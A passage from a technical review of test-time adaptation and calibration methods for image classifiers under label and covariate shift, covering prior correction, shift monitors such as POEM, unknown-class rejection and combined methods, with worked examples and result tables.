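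For the vision transformer, SICL's errors with one corruption are identical on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, as are PseudoCal's. This suggests a copying mistake, so these results need checking. Nam and colleagues also chose each calibration method's settings on images with Gaussian noise, but a deployed system might have no labelled examples for choosing them.

SICL's style assumption could fail in a task such as separating ripe from unripe tomatoes, because colour affects the channel means. SICL also needs many extra passes through most of the network, although five variants of each kind were enough to bring the average error below 10% on CIFAR-100-C. It gives a confidence only for the predicted class, while prior correction needs a probability for every class.

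### Errors that prior correction inherits

Prior correction multiplies the odds between two classes by a fixed factor, so any error in the original odds remains. Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% probability of flu when the true probability in the training population is 70%. The model's odds are 9 when they should be 2.33, so they are too high by a factor of 3.9. If flu becomes rarer and a correction using the right priors divides the odds by four, the model's probability falls to 69%, but the true probability is now 37%. The odds are still too high by a factor of 3.9, and the error in the probability has grown from 20 to 32 percentage points.

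EM, which estimates the new priors from the model's predictions, has the further problem that inaccurate probabilities distort the estimate. Alexandari and colleagues therefore recalibrate the model before running EM. They found that temperature scaling alone left large errors in the average probability of each class, so they add a bias b_k for each class k. The new logit is

z_k/T + b_k,

where z_k is the old one. They choose T and the biases together by minimising log loss on labelled hold-out data from the training population. They then average the recalibrated predictions over the same data to get the old priors, and run EM on the test data as usual.

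Using the model's average predictions as the old priors keeps EM from finding a shift when none has occurred. Suppose 73% of people in the training population are healthy but the model's average probability of "healthy" is 80%. If EM starts from 73%, its first estimate on new data from the same population is 80%, so it treats the model's bias as a change in the population. Starting from 80% avoids this error.

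Alexandari and colleagues tested the procedure on photographs of the retina, which a network classified as healthy or as showing one of four grades of diabetic eye disease. About 73% of the eyes in the training population were healthy. The researchers changed this share to 50% or 90% in the test data and measured how much EM changed accuracy, in this case using 1,500 hold-out images.

| Calibration before EM | Old priors | 50% healthy | 90% healthy |
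|---|---|---|---|
| None | Average predictions | +2.2 points | +1.6 points |
| Temperature only | Average predictions | +2.7 points | +2.1 points |
| Temperature and class biases | Average predictions | +4.6 points | +3.7 points |
| Temperature only | Label counts | −65.3 points | −91.8 points |
| Temperature and class biases | Label counts | +4.6 points | +3.7 points |

Temperature scaling alone lowered ECE on unshifted images from 8.7% to 3.9%, but following it with EM using the wrong old priors made the classifier almost useless. Adding a bias for each class to temperature scaling makes the average predictions closely match the label counts, so the choice of old priors no longer matters.

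Recalibration also changed which estimator worked best. On CIFAR-10 with a severe shift, recalibrating with class biases reduced the squared error of EM's estimated prior ratios from 0.0080 to 0.0002. BBSE, which uses the classifier's confusion matrix, had an error of about 0.001 with or without recalibration.

These results show that recalibration improves the estimated priors and accuracy under label shift. They don't directly show that the corrected probabilities are well calibrated, because Alexandari and colleagues measured ECE and log loss only on unshifted data. Alexandari and colleagues also found that log loss was a better predictor than ECE of how much a calibration method would help EM.

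### When adjustment must reduce the loss

Heiser and colleagues adjust a model's predictions so that their averages match the exact class shares. Their method has a stronger guarantee because it always lowers the chosen proper loss, whatever the kind of shift, unless the averages already match.

The adjustment replaces the model's predictions with the closest set of predictions whose averages match the true class shares, using the chosen loss to measure distance. The true labels, written as zeros and ones, also have averages that match these shares. The adjustment therefore always brings the predictions closer to the labels, much as moving a point straight to a flat wall brings it closer to every point on the wall.

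In the earlier fraud example, the average prediction was 30% and the true share was 20%. Subtracting 0.1 from every fraud probability lowers the Brier score by exactly 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Some predictions get worse, including those for most genuine frauds, but the average score must improve.

The guarantee no longer holds when the share is estimated. In this example, subtraction helps if the estimate is closer to the true 20% than the original average of 30%. An estimate of 14% lowers the Brier score by 0.013, but an estimate of 8% raises it by 0.009.

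Prior correction has no such guarantee, even with exact class shares, because its other assumptions may not hold. Heiser and colleagues compared it with their own adjustments on 590 sets of predictions, after introducing label shift, covariate shift, changed labels or all three. They added errors of up to eight percentage points to the class shares. With exact shares, prior correction sometimes raised the loss, while their adjustments never did. With inexact shares, their adjustments sometimes raised it too. On average, though, they lowered the Brier score more than prior correction did in all 15 combinations of shift size and estimation error, and lowered log loss more in 13 of the 15.

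### Direct comparisons on CLIP

Few experiments directly compare the calibration of weight updates and output adjustment, because most papers on adapting CLIP report little besides accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using shared code and the settings that each method's developers recommend. The table gives results for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The last column averages ImageNet and four of its variants.

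| Method | What changes | Accuracy, fine-grained | ECE, fine-grained | ECE, ImageNet group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | Nothing | 55.8% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| TPT | Prompt | 57.8% | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| C-TPT | Prompt | 57.4% | 6.6% | 12.0% |
| TPS | Class vectors | 56.9% | 21.2% | 36.5% |
| MTA | Combined features of copies | 56.8% | 12.2% | 21.0% |
| TDA | Memory | 58.1% | 9.2% | 11.5% |
| ECALP | Memory | 59.4% | 32.2% | 53.0% |

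Every method made CLIP more accurate on the fine-grained datasets but worsened its calibration. The amount of worsening had little to do with whether the method used gradients. C-TPT, a version of TPT, adds a loss term that controls how widely the text vectors of different classes are spread. This removed most of TPT's extra calibration error on the fine-grained datasets but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. C-TPT was better calibrated on those datasets than TDA, which updates no parameters, and about equal to TDA on the ImageNet group.

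ECALP had the highest accuracy but also by far the highest ECE. On ordinary ImageNet, its accuracy of 60.5% and ECE of 39.3% add up to almost 100%, so it was probably close to 100% confident in nearly every prediction. The cause may be the scale of its scores rather than how it uses its memory. If so, a higher temperature would remove much of the calibration error without changing any predicted class, but choosing that temperature would normally require labels.

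Sheng and colleagues also tested whether confidence helps to detect images from unknown classes. They removed half of the class names from each fine-grained dataset and measured how often CLIP was more confident about an image from a remaining class than about one from a removed class. Here too, both approaches made confidence slightly less useful, as the rate fell from 66.2% for CLIP alone to 64.6% with TPT, 65.6% with C-TPT and 63.5% with MTA, which leaves the weights fixed.

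*Ultra-Light Test-Time Adaptation for Vision–Language Models* (Kim, 2025) reports a more favourable result for output adjustment. Its method, UL-TTA, keeps CLIP's encoders fixed and uses confident test images to update the class vectors and class priors with running averages. It uses one temperature to choose the class and another to report probabilities, so sharpening the predictions needn't raise the reported confidence. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE.

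| Dataset | CLIP alone | Tent | UL-TTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 89.1% / 5.2% | 90.0% / 4.9% | 91.3% / 3.2% |
| DomainNet | 55.4% / 11.2% | 56.7% / 10.5% | 60.1% / 6.8% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.0% / 14.8% | 47.4% / 11.9% | 50.3% / 7.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 38.8% / 17.1% | 40.0% / 15.2% | 42.5% / 12.7% |

UL-TTA had the lowest ECE on all six datasets, but Tent also had lower ECE than unadapted CLIP on all six. That contradicts Kim's own remark that methods like Tent frequently worsen calibration. Tent could still lower ECE if its gains in accuracy outweigh the added confidence.

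These numbers need independent confirmation. The abstract gives an average accuracy gain of 4.7 points, but the gains on the six datasets average 3.3, and 4.7 is the gain on DomainNet alone. Kim also suggests that one could tune the reporting temperature using "delayed accuracy", which would require labels.

UL-TTA's component tests on DomainNet are more informative about output adjustment in general. Using one temperature for both purposes raised ECE from 6.8% to 9.6%. Removing the limits on how far the class vectors, priors and temperature can move raised ECE to 12.2%, worse than CLIP alone, although accuracy was still 2.7 points above CLIP's.

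## What must be true of the test data, and can it be checked?

Every correction relies on conditions that the test data may not meet. Some, such as a large enough batch, are easy to check without labels. The most important conditions concern how inputs relate to labels, and unlabelled data alone can't confirm them.

| Method | What it needs | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Prior correction | Inputs within each class keep their distribution | It mistakes other changes, such as fog, for a change in class shares |
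| Prior correction with estimated priors | Enough test data for the number of classes | Noisy priors can make predictions worse than no correction |
| LAME | Neighbours in feature space share a class | Wrong labels spread between neighbours |
| Stateful methods (TDA, DoTA, T3A) | Confident predictions are mostly right, and earlier inputs resemble later ones | The memory fills with wrong or outdated examples |
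| New batch normalisation statistics | Large batches with mixed classes and one shared corruption | The new statistics are noisy, remove evidence of the class or suit no single corruption |
| Entropy minimisation | Confidence tracks correctness, and classes are mixed over time | Updates strengthen mistakes, and the model can collapse |
| All of these | Every input belongs to a known class | Unknown inputs get a known label and can distort other predictions |

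Some of these conditions conflict. A batch of 64 video frames showing one dog suits LAME, because neighbouring frames share a class, but it gives misleading normalisation statistics. A shuffled batch drawn from 1,000 classes gives more representative statistics but suits LAME less, because few of its images share a class.

### An inconsistency in LAME's assumptions

Boudiaf and colleagues assume covariate shift, which keeps p(y | x) fixed, but they also allow the class priors to change. Both can hold if p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, also changes. Some of their tests don't meet this condition, because they resample ordinary ImageNet images to make some classes more common, which changes the priors but not p(x | y).

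Let r_y be the ratio of the new prior of class y to the old one. If p(x | y) is fixed, Bayes' rule gives

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × r_y / Σ_k p_old(k | x) r_k.

For this to equal p_old(y | x), r_y must equal the denominator for every class that x could belong to. The denominator doesn't depend on y, so all the classes possible for a given input must have grown or shrunk by the same factor.

Suppose cats and dogs were equally common in training, and a blurred image has a 60% probability of being a dog. If dogs fall to 20% of the population, r is 0.4 for dogs and 1.6 for cats, and the probability that the image is a dog falls to 27%. An image's class probabilities stay the same only in special cases. For example, they don't change if each image could come from only one class, or if classes that can be confused with each other change by the same factor, as when wolves and huskies both double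 while cats become rarer.

The inconsistency probably matters little for clear photographs, where p(y | x) is close to 0 or 1. It also doesn't invalidate LAME's update, which never uses the assumption. But it does affect why a model would need adapting. A model that had learned p(y | x) perfectly would need no correction if p(y | x) never changed, but under label shift it would need one for ambiguous inputs.

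### Two worlds with the same test inputs

Suppose a clinic's patients all have either flu or a cold, and a classifier predicts which illness a patient has using only whether they have a fever. In the training data, the two illnesses were equally common, and 80% of flu patients and 20% of cold patients had a fever. Half of all patients therefore had a fever, and the probability of flu was 80% with a fever and 20% without. At test time, the share of patients with a fever rises to 74%.

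In one world, the cause is a flu outbreak, which produces label shift. The share of patients with flu, q, must satisfy 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.74, so q is 90%. In the other world, a telephone service has started sending people with a fever to the clinic and advising others to stay at home. This is covariate shift because the service selects people by temperature alone, which leaves the probability of flu unchanged both for people with a fever and for people without one.

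| | Outbreak | Telephone service |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 74% | 74% |
| Probability of flu with a fever | 97% | 80% |
| Probability of flu without a fever | 69% | 20% |
| Best prediction without a fever | Flu | Cold |
| Accuracy of the original classifier | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy after prior correction | 90% | 64% |

With enough data, EM would estimate flu's share at 90% in both worlds and predict flu for everyone. This gains ten points in the outbreak and loses about 16 in the other world. More unlabelled patients wouldn't help, because the inputs have the same distribution in both.

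Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the training distribution and the new p(x) exactly, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible p_new(y | x). Assuming either label shift or covariate shift is enough, but the two assumptions usually give different answers. No method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled data can therefore work for every kind of shift.

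Knowing how the data arise can help to choose between label shift and covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with predicting causes from effects, such as diseases from symptoms, and covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. This is only a guide, because in the clinic example the disease causes the fever in both scenarios, but the telephone service produces covariate shift by selecting patients on their symptoms.

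### Label shift can sometimes be ruled out

Under label shift, the new inputs must be a mixture of the old classes in new proportions. Suppose the clinic records high, mild or no fever, and that 30% of flu patients and 30% of cold patients in the training data had a mild fever. Then 30% of any mixture of the two groups will have a mild fever. If 50% of the new patients have a mild fever, the change can't be pure label shift.

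Lipton and colleagues suggest a check based on this idea. It reweights the training examples by the estimated prior ratios and compares their features with those of the test inputs. A difference larger than sampling error is evidence against label shift. Comparing only the frequencies of the predicted classes would be a much weaker check, because BBSE chooses the ratios to make those frequencies match. But passing the full check doesn't confirm label shift, since both worlds in the two-symptom clinic would pass.

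Covariate shift is even harder to test, because p(y | x) can stay fixed however the frequencies of the training inputs change. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that this assumption can't be tested directly in its setting, which has no test labels.

Weaker assumptions can also be enough to identify the new distribution, though they still concern the unseen labels. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows the distribution of inputs within each class to change, but only in restricted ways. It also assumes that every class appears in the test data and that no class's input distribution is a weighted sum of the others'.

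### Tests for changed predictions

A simpler check is to compare how often a fixed classifier predicts each class on hold-out data and on test data. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a pneumonia detector flags 0.1% of patients in the months after its release and 5% in January, so the inputs must have changed, because the model is the same.

A significant difference between a classifier's prediction frequencies on the validation and test data is evidence of some kind of shift. Under label shift with an invertible confusion matrix, any change in class shares also changes the prediction frequencies. Lipton and colleagues compared these frequencies on handwritten digits after removing half of the fives from the training and validation data. Their test detected the difference more reliably than a standard test on the images, and it improved as they trained the classifier longer.

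The test can miss a severe loss of accuracy if the mistakes cancel out. In the earlier example with two features, corruption cut accuracy from 100% to 50%, but the predictions stayed evenly split between the classes. The test also can't identify the type of shift, because the share of flu predictions in the clinic rises from 50% to 74% in both worlds.

Small samples also limit this check. If a classifier flags 10% of hold-out items, it has about a 7% chance of flagging at least 15 of 100 unshifted test items, so 15 flags would be weak evidence of shift. Flagging 150 of 1,000 would be very strong evidence. Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on new data every day for 20 days, has a 64% chance of at least one.

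### POEM's bets on entropy

Sequential tests solve the problem of repeated checking. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, introduced POEM, which bets toy money that the entropy of a model's predictions has changed:

1. Before deployment, record the entropies of the original model's predictions on unlabelled hold-out images from the training distribution.
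2. For each test image, find the share u of those entropies that are no higher than its own. Without a shift, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5.
3. Before seeing u, choose a stake ε between −2 and 2, based on earlier images.
4. Start with one unit of money and multiply it by 1 + ε(u − 0.5) after each image.

Without a shift, the expected multiplier is 1 for any stake, so no strategy makes money on average. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, even if someone checks it after every image. If fog makes the model less certain, so that u is 0.7 for every image, a stake of 1 makes the money grow by 20% per image and pass 20 units after 17 images.

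This test detects changes in the average of u, so it can miss other changes. If half the images have u = 0.1 and half have u = 0.9, the average is still 0.5, and a stake of 1 loses 16% of the money on each pair of images, one from each half. More seriously, the test can't detect new mistakes that the model makes with its usual confidence.

It can also raise an alarm when the model doesn't need to adapt. If a model is less certain about cats than dogs, a larger share of cats in the test data raises the average entropy. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that label shift could trigger unnecessary adaptation in this way.

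POEM also uses the bets to update the normalisation layers. It replaces u with a target,

½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u,

and takes a gradient step towards the entropy at that percentile of the hold-out data. With ε = 1 and u = 0.7, the target is 0.595, so the step lowers the entropy. With ε = −1 and u = 0.3, the target is 0.405, so the step raises it, which Tent's loss would never do. If there is no shift, ε stays near zero and the model hardly changes.

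On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with one image per update, Bar and colleagues measured these accuracies:

| Method | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 with group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 51.7% | 31.4% |
| Tent | 62.2% | 25.5% |
| SAR | 64.0% | 36.0% |
| EATA | 64.1% | 38.6% |
| POEM | 67.4% | 38.9% |

On ordinary ImageNet, all the methods kept about the original accuracy, but the others tended to worsen calibration, while POEM barely changed it.

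Adaptation makes the monitor harder to interpret, though. POEM trains the model to match the distribution of entropies it had before the shift, and the monitor measures that same distribution. If the monitor's evidence of a shift stops growing, the model may have recovered, or it may be making mistakes with the same levels of confidence as before.

### Estimating the error rate

A monitor would be more useful if it tracked the error rate itself. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which sets a confidence threshold on labelled hold-out data. If the classifier is 80% accurate there, the threshold is the value that 80% of hold-out predictions exceed. If only 55% of test predictions exceed it, the estimated test accuracy is 55%. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they also prove that the method must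 fail for some shifts.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, build an alarm for models whose weights keep changing. It flags predictions with low confidence and uses 1,000 labelled hold-out examples to reset the threshold for each updated model. Leaving out the margins for sampling error, its lower bound on the test error is

share of test items flagged − share of hold-out items flagged but correct.

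If 45% of test predictions are flagged, and 10% of hold-out predictions were flagged but correct, the lower bound on the test error is 45% − 10% = 35%. With an error of 20% on the original data and a tolerance of five points, the alarm is raised because 35% exceeds the threshold of 25%.

The bound is valid only if the share of uncertain but correct predictions doesn't rise too much. Suppose the 45% of test predictions that are flagged are made up of 25% that are correct and 20% that are wrong, as shares of all predictions, and another 5% are wrong but not flagged. The true error is then only 25%, and the alarm is false. Schirmer and colleagues point out that checking this condition requires labels from the test stream. In their experiments, it held in nearly all cases for adapted models.

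With noisy images at the highest severity, the alarm went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested, and it did not go off on ordinary ImageNet. It also detected a collapse induced by running Tent with a high learning rate, even though the model's confidence had become unreliable. Resetting the threshold on labelled hold-out data probably helped, because a collapsed model gets most of those examples wrong too.

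The alarm failed on severe shifts for T3A and another method that changes only the last layer. Schirmer and colleagues fixed this by replacing confidence with the distance to the nearest class average. The alarm can also be slow to detect a rise in error after a long good period, because it tracks the average error since the start. If the error is 20% for 900 steps and then jumps to 60%, the average takes another 129 steps to pass 25%, even if every error is known.

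### A small labelled sample

Labels can distinguish between possible worlds that unlabelled data can't tell apart, however much of it there is. In the clinic, a doctor could test 20 randomly chosen patients without a fever for flu. About 14 would have it in the outbreak, and about 4 would in the other world.

A labelled random sample also measures accuracy directly, whatever the type of shift. Schirmer and colleagues describe a version of their alarm that uses labels. Its false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on how confidence relates to errors, but it does require independent data, so it wouldn't strictly apply to video frames.

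A sample of 100 labelled examples gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the measured accuracy is 80%, the 95% margin is about eight points either way, so a loss of two points would go unnoticed. A class that makes up 1% of the stream would appear about once. The estimate also goes out of date when conditions change, and it can be misleading if people label only the predictions that look doubtful.

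### When the data contain unknown classes

A classifier trained on cats and dogs cannot label a fox correctly, so a safe system would reject it. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tests whether weight-updating methods can reject unknown classes while still recognising known ones. In the main experiments, half of each batch came from known classes and half from unknown ones, all severely corrupted. One test mixed CIFAR-10-C with corrupted photographs of house numbers.

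They rejected predictions whose entropy was above a threshold. An image from a known class counted as correct only if the model accepted it and gave the right label. The table compares a threshold chosen for known classes alone, which rejects almost nothing, with one chosen for the best average on known and unknown classes.

| Method | Known classes, almost no rejection | Known classes, balanced threshold | Unknown images rejected, balanced threshold |
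|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.2% | 59.8% |
| SoTTA | 86.2% | 73.0% | 44.0% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 69.4% | 65.2% |
| SAR | 85.5% | 66.1% | 78.5% |
| UniEnt+ | 84.5% | 64.9% | 90.1% |

SoTTA learns only from confident predictions, and OSTTA skips images on which the model's confidence falls after an update. UniEnt+ lowers entropy on images that seem to belong to known classes and raises it on the others. It rejected more images from unknown classes than the other methods did, but with the balanced threshold its accuracy on known classes fell by nearly 20 points. Li and Shelhamer chose the same thresholds on the test corruptions as on four others, so the thresholds can be set without the test corruptions, though this still takes labelled images from both known and unknown classes.

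Tent raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 85.3%, but made confidence less reliable for detecting images from unknown classes. The chance that an image from a known class received higher confidence than one from an unknown class fell from 77.9% to 70.0%. When the unknown classes came from CIFAR-100-C, this chance fell by less than one percentage point.

The methods' own filters were also unreliable. SAR's filter excluded only 9% of the house numbers, and OSTTA's excluded 53%. SAR wasn't designed for unknown classes or for the batch normalisation used in this test. In a separate ImageNet test with whole batches of images from unknown classes, the loss on those images fell slightly as adaptation continued, so the model was becoming more confident in answers that couldn't be right.

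Better accuracy didn't bring better rejection of unknown classes on ImageNet-C either. Li and Shelhamer mixed the dataset with corrupted images of similar but unknown classes. OSTTA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.2% to 38.3%, but the chance that a known image received more confidence than an unknown one stayed at about 43%, worse than guessing. As the share of unknown images rose from 25% to 75%, OSTTA's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 35.0%. Tent scored 5.6% with equal shares of known and unknown images and 9.6% with no unknown images, so unknown classes explain only part of its low accuracy.

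Some of the sensitivity comes from the network. When the share of unknown images rose from 25% to 75%, SAR's accuracy fell from 29.6% to 18.4% on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, which computes its statistics from known and unknown images together. SAR's accuracy stayed between 53.7% and 55.6% on a vision transformer with layer normalisation.

Li and Shelhamer also replaced softmax with a separate probability for each class, so all the probabilities can be low at once. On the house-number test, this raised the chance that Tent gives an image from a known class more confidence than one from an unknown class from 70.0% to 83.0%, and lowered known-class accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, the change required retraining the last layer on the original training data.

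The benchmark includes no methods that keep the weights fixed, so it can't show whether adjusting outputs works better. Unknown classes can also distort prior correction. Suppose a stream has 40 cats, 40 dogs and 20 foxes, and an otherwise accurate classifier labels every fox as a dog. The estimated share of dogs is then 60%. If cats and dogs were equally common in training, the correction multiplies every image's odds of being a dog by 1.5, even though the stream has equal numbers of both.

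## Does combining the two approaches work better?

Combining the two approaches usually works better when the images and the class shares change together, which is common. In *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out that buildings are common in cities and trees in forests, so a change of scene also changes the class shares. Weight updates can repair features that the new scene distorts, and output adjustment can account for the new class frequencies. In several experiments, the combination improved accuracy by more than ten points over weight updates alone. Those gains came mostly from streams with very uneven classes. When the imbalance was milder, a combination sometimes did worse than one of its two methods used alone.

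### Correcting for the same imbalance twice

Prior correction replaces the class shares built into a model's probabilities with new ones. Before adaptation, the built-in shares are roughly those of the training data, but weight updates change them in a direction that depends on the method. Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*, prove for a simplified network that each entropy minimisation update on a class-imbalanced stream raises the dominant class's logit more than any other. Recomputing batch normalisation statistics has the opposite effect. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that it makes networks mistake images of common classes for rarer ones.

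Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs is tested on a stream of images that is 80% cats. The right correction multiplies the odds of "cat" by four. An image with original odds of 1 to 6 now has a 40% probability of being a cat, so "dog" is still the best answer. But if updating the weights by entropy minimisation has already multiplied the odds by four, correcting the outputs as well multiplies them by 16 in total. The probability of "cat" rises to 73%, and the classifier wrongly predicts "cat". Without labels, it is hard to tell how much of the imbalance the updated weights already account for.

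One way around this is to keep the adapted model balanced, so that its built-in class shares are known. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2023) pushes the model's outputs towards equal class shares by giving less weight in training to images whose predictions resemble the recent average. A balanced model will underperform on a correlated stream even if it has adapted well to the corruption, so the paper applies prior correction afterwards.

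### Putting the class shares inside the loss

Weerasinghe and colleagues study streams that contain only some of a model's classes, such as a production line that makes the same few products for long periods. Their method, logit-adjusted entropy minimisation, changes the loss of an existing method such as Tent:

1. Count how many images in the batch the model assigns to each class, take the square root of each count, and rescale the results to sum to one.
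2. Average these shares with the previous estimate, giving the new batch a weight of 90%. Call the result π.
3. Add τ ln π_k to the logit of each class k, where τ is normally 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the resulting probabilities and take the usual gradient step.

Because the added term already favours the common classes, the entropy is low without much change to the weights. In the earlier example of collapse, ten batches of cats raised Tent's shift to 1.52. With the new loss, the estimated share of cats is 95% after one batch, which adds ln 19 = 2.94 to the cats' log-odds of 2. At log-odds of 4.94 the entropy gradient is tiny, so the shift rises by only 0.03, and by about 0.04 over all ten batches. The model still recognises the first dogs. (This assumes that the final predictions use the ordinary logits, without the added term.)

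For their main test, Weerasinghe and colleagues repeated images from 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-C to make a stream of 150,000 for each corruption. They measured accuracy on separate images from all 1,000 classes and averaged it over the run. An unadapted ResNet-50 scored 18.0%.

| Method | Ordinary loss | With class shares in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 23.7% | 34.4% |
| DeYO | 22.3% | 30.3% |
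| EATA | 25.9% | 29.4% |
| SAR | 32.6% | 34.5% |

(One of the paper's tables gives the severity of these corruptions as 5 and another as 3. The unadapted score matches other studies at severity 5.)

Most of Tent's gain from the new loss seems to come from preventing a later decline in accuracy. On foggy images, plain Tent averaged 39.4%, but its reported ratio of peak to average accuracy implies a peak of about 51.4%. The new loss raised the average to 52.1% but the peak only to about 52.6%. The gains were smaller elsewhere. With a tenth of the classes in the stream, Tent improved from 56.7% to 59.6% on severely corrupted CIFAR-100-C images and from 54.5% to 55.0% on DomainNet-126, which includes sketches and paintings.

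Accuracy depends heavily on how the class shares are estimated. Estimating them by averaging the predicted probabilities, instead of counting predicted classes, raised Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C only to 28.5%.

The paper does not compare against output adjustment alone. Prior correction would probably do badly on this test anyway, because most of the tested classes never appear in the stream. The gain comes from protecting the weights, so anyone who wants predictions to reflect the stream's class proportions would still have to correct the outputs.

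The new loss also lowered EATA's accuracy in some tests, from 23.1% to 18.8% on motion blur and from 51.4% to 22.9% on fog with a vision transformer. EATA already skips images whose predictions resemble the running average, so adding the loss may counter the same imbalance twice, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

### Adapting the weights, then refining the outputs

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios*, keep the two corrections separate. Their method, GRoTTA, first trains the model to make balanced predictions:

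1. It stores up to 1,024 recent images, with an equal limit for each predicted class. When a class is full, a new image replaces the oldest.
2. It draws random batches from this memory to update running normalisation statistics.
3. It trains the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, mostly on images from the memory. The model learns to match the predictions of both the original model and a slowly changing average of itself.

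GRoTTA then refines the predictions for each test batch. If p_i is the model's prediction for image i and s_ij is the weight of its neighbour j, the refined predictions satisfy

z_i = (1 − λ) p_i + λ Σ_j s_ij z_j,

where each image's neighbour weights sum to one. Like LAME, this encourages images with similar features to share a class. Suppose two images are each other's only neighbour, λ is 0.6, and their probabilities of being a cat are 90% and 40%. The refined probabilities are 71% and 59%, so the second image changes class.

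The strength of this bias-guided output adaptation depends on how unevenly the batch's predictions are spread across classes. GRoTTA computes an imbalance score ζ, which is zero when all classes have equal shares and close to one when every image gets the same class. It uses ζ to set λ, then gives the class chosen by the refinement a weight of ζ and the balanced prediction a weight of 1 − ζ. In a batch of 64 images split evenly between two of 100 classes, ζ is about 0.70. In a typical shuffled batch with 100 equally common classes, it is about 0.10, so the refinement has little influence.

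Li and colleagues tested GRoTTA on streams that pass through 15 corruptions while the class proportions keep changing. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100-C. The last column averages the error rates over four levels of imbalance, including the two shown.

| Version | Mildest imbalance | Most severe imbalance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 46.0% | 47.1% | 46.6% |
| LAME alone | 42.1% | 33.5% | 36.1% |
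| New statistics from the memory | 37.0% | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| New statistics and trained weights | 34.4% | 38.9% | 37.0% |
| The same, plus refinement with fixed λ | 29.5% | 16.3% | 20.6% |
| Full GRoTTA | 31.0% | 10.2% | 18.6% |

LAME alone reduced error by 10.5 points on average, and adapting the model alone reduced it by 9.6. Combining model adaptation with GRoTTA's own refinement reduced it by 28.0, more than the sum of those two reductions. This is probably because repaired features make neighbours more likely to share a class, and better initial predictions give the refinement more correct labels to spread. Of the improvement from adapting the model, gradient training accounted for only 1.3 points and the new statistics for most of the rest. Scaling the refinement with the imbalance helped on the most imbalanced streams but added 1.5 points of error on the least imbalanced.

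On ImageNet-C, the combination's advantage depended on the degree of class imbalance. With the most uneven classes, GRoTTA's error was 53.7%, against 74.7% for LAME and 86.2% for RoTTA, an earlier version that adapts the model without refining its outputs. With the mildest imbalance, GRoTTA's error was 78.9%, worse than both RoTTA's 71.0% and the 72.8% from recomputing the statistics for each batch.

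GRoTTA uses neighbours because Li and colleagues consider direct estimates of the class shares unreliable when the shares change quickly. Results for ODS, which estimates the shares and gives rarer classes more weight in training, support this. Jang and Chung found that ODS scored 76.5% and Tent 70.4% on a version of CIFAR-10-C with uneven but steady class shares. On Li and colleagues' changing CIFAR-10-C streams, ODS had an error rate of 77.1%, compared with 43.8% for the unadapted model.

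### Learning the correction before deployment

Jang and Chung's method, DART, learns to undo the mistakes that new batch statistics cause when classes are uneven. These mistakes follow a pattern that is similar across corruptions. If most images are planes, for example, the network misclassifies many of them, often as ships. DART learns such patterns from labelled training data before deployment:

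1. It draws batches with many different class shares from the training data and runs them through the classifier, using each batch's own normalisation statistics.
2. For each batch, it computes the average prediction and a measure of how confident the predictions are.
3. A small network takes these two inputs and produces a matrix W and a vector b. The corrected logits are zW + b, where z is the row of original logits.
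4. Training adjusts the small network so that the corrected predictions match the labels. A penalty keeps the correction close to zero on balanced batches.

The confidence input is necessary because the average prediction can be misleading. As the imbalance grows, the average at first moves away from equal shares, but under severe imbalance the predictions become so uncertain that the average returns to nearly equal shares. Including the confidence input raised accuracy by 3.2 to 6.7 points.

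The vector b adds the same amount to a class's logit for every image, as prior correction does. The matrix W can also make the correction depend on the other logits. Suppose the model often mistakes planes for ships, and W adds 0.3 times the ship logit to the plane logit. An image with logits of 2.0 for plane and 2.2 for ship then gets 2.66 for plane, which changes the prediction to plane. An image of a frog with logits of 1.8 for plane, 0.2 for ship and 2.0 for frog gets only 1.86 for plane, so the prediction is still frog. Adding 0.66 to every plane logit would have changed that prediction to plane.

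At test time, DART computes W and b from the original weights with the new statistics, even if Tent is updating another copy of the model. Tent's changes therefore can't affect the estimated correction. DART applies the correction to the updated model's logits, and Tent can then learn from the corrected predictions.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for a network trained on balanced classes. In the last column, the most common class has 100 times as many test images as the rarest.

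| Method | Equal classes | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 71.7% | 71.3% | 71.4% |
| New batch statistics | 85.2% | 79.0% | 67.0% |
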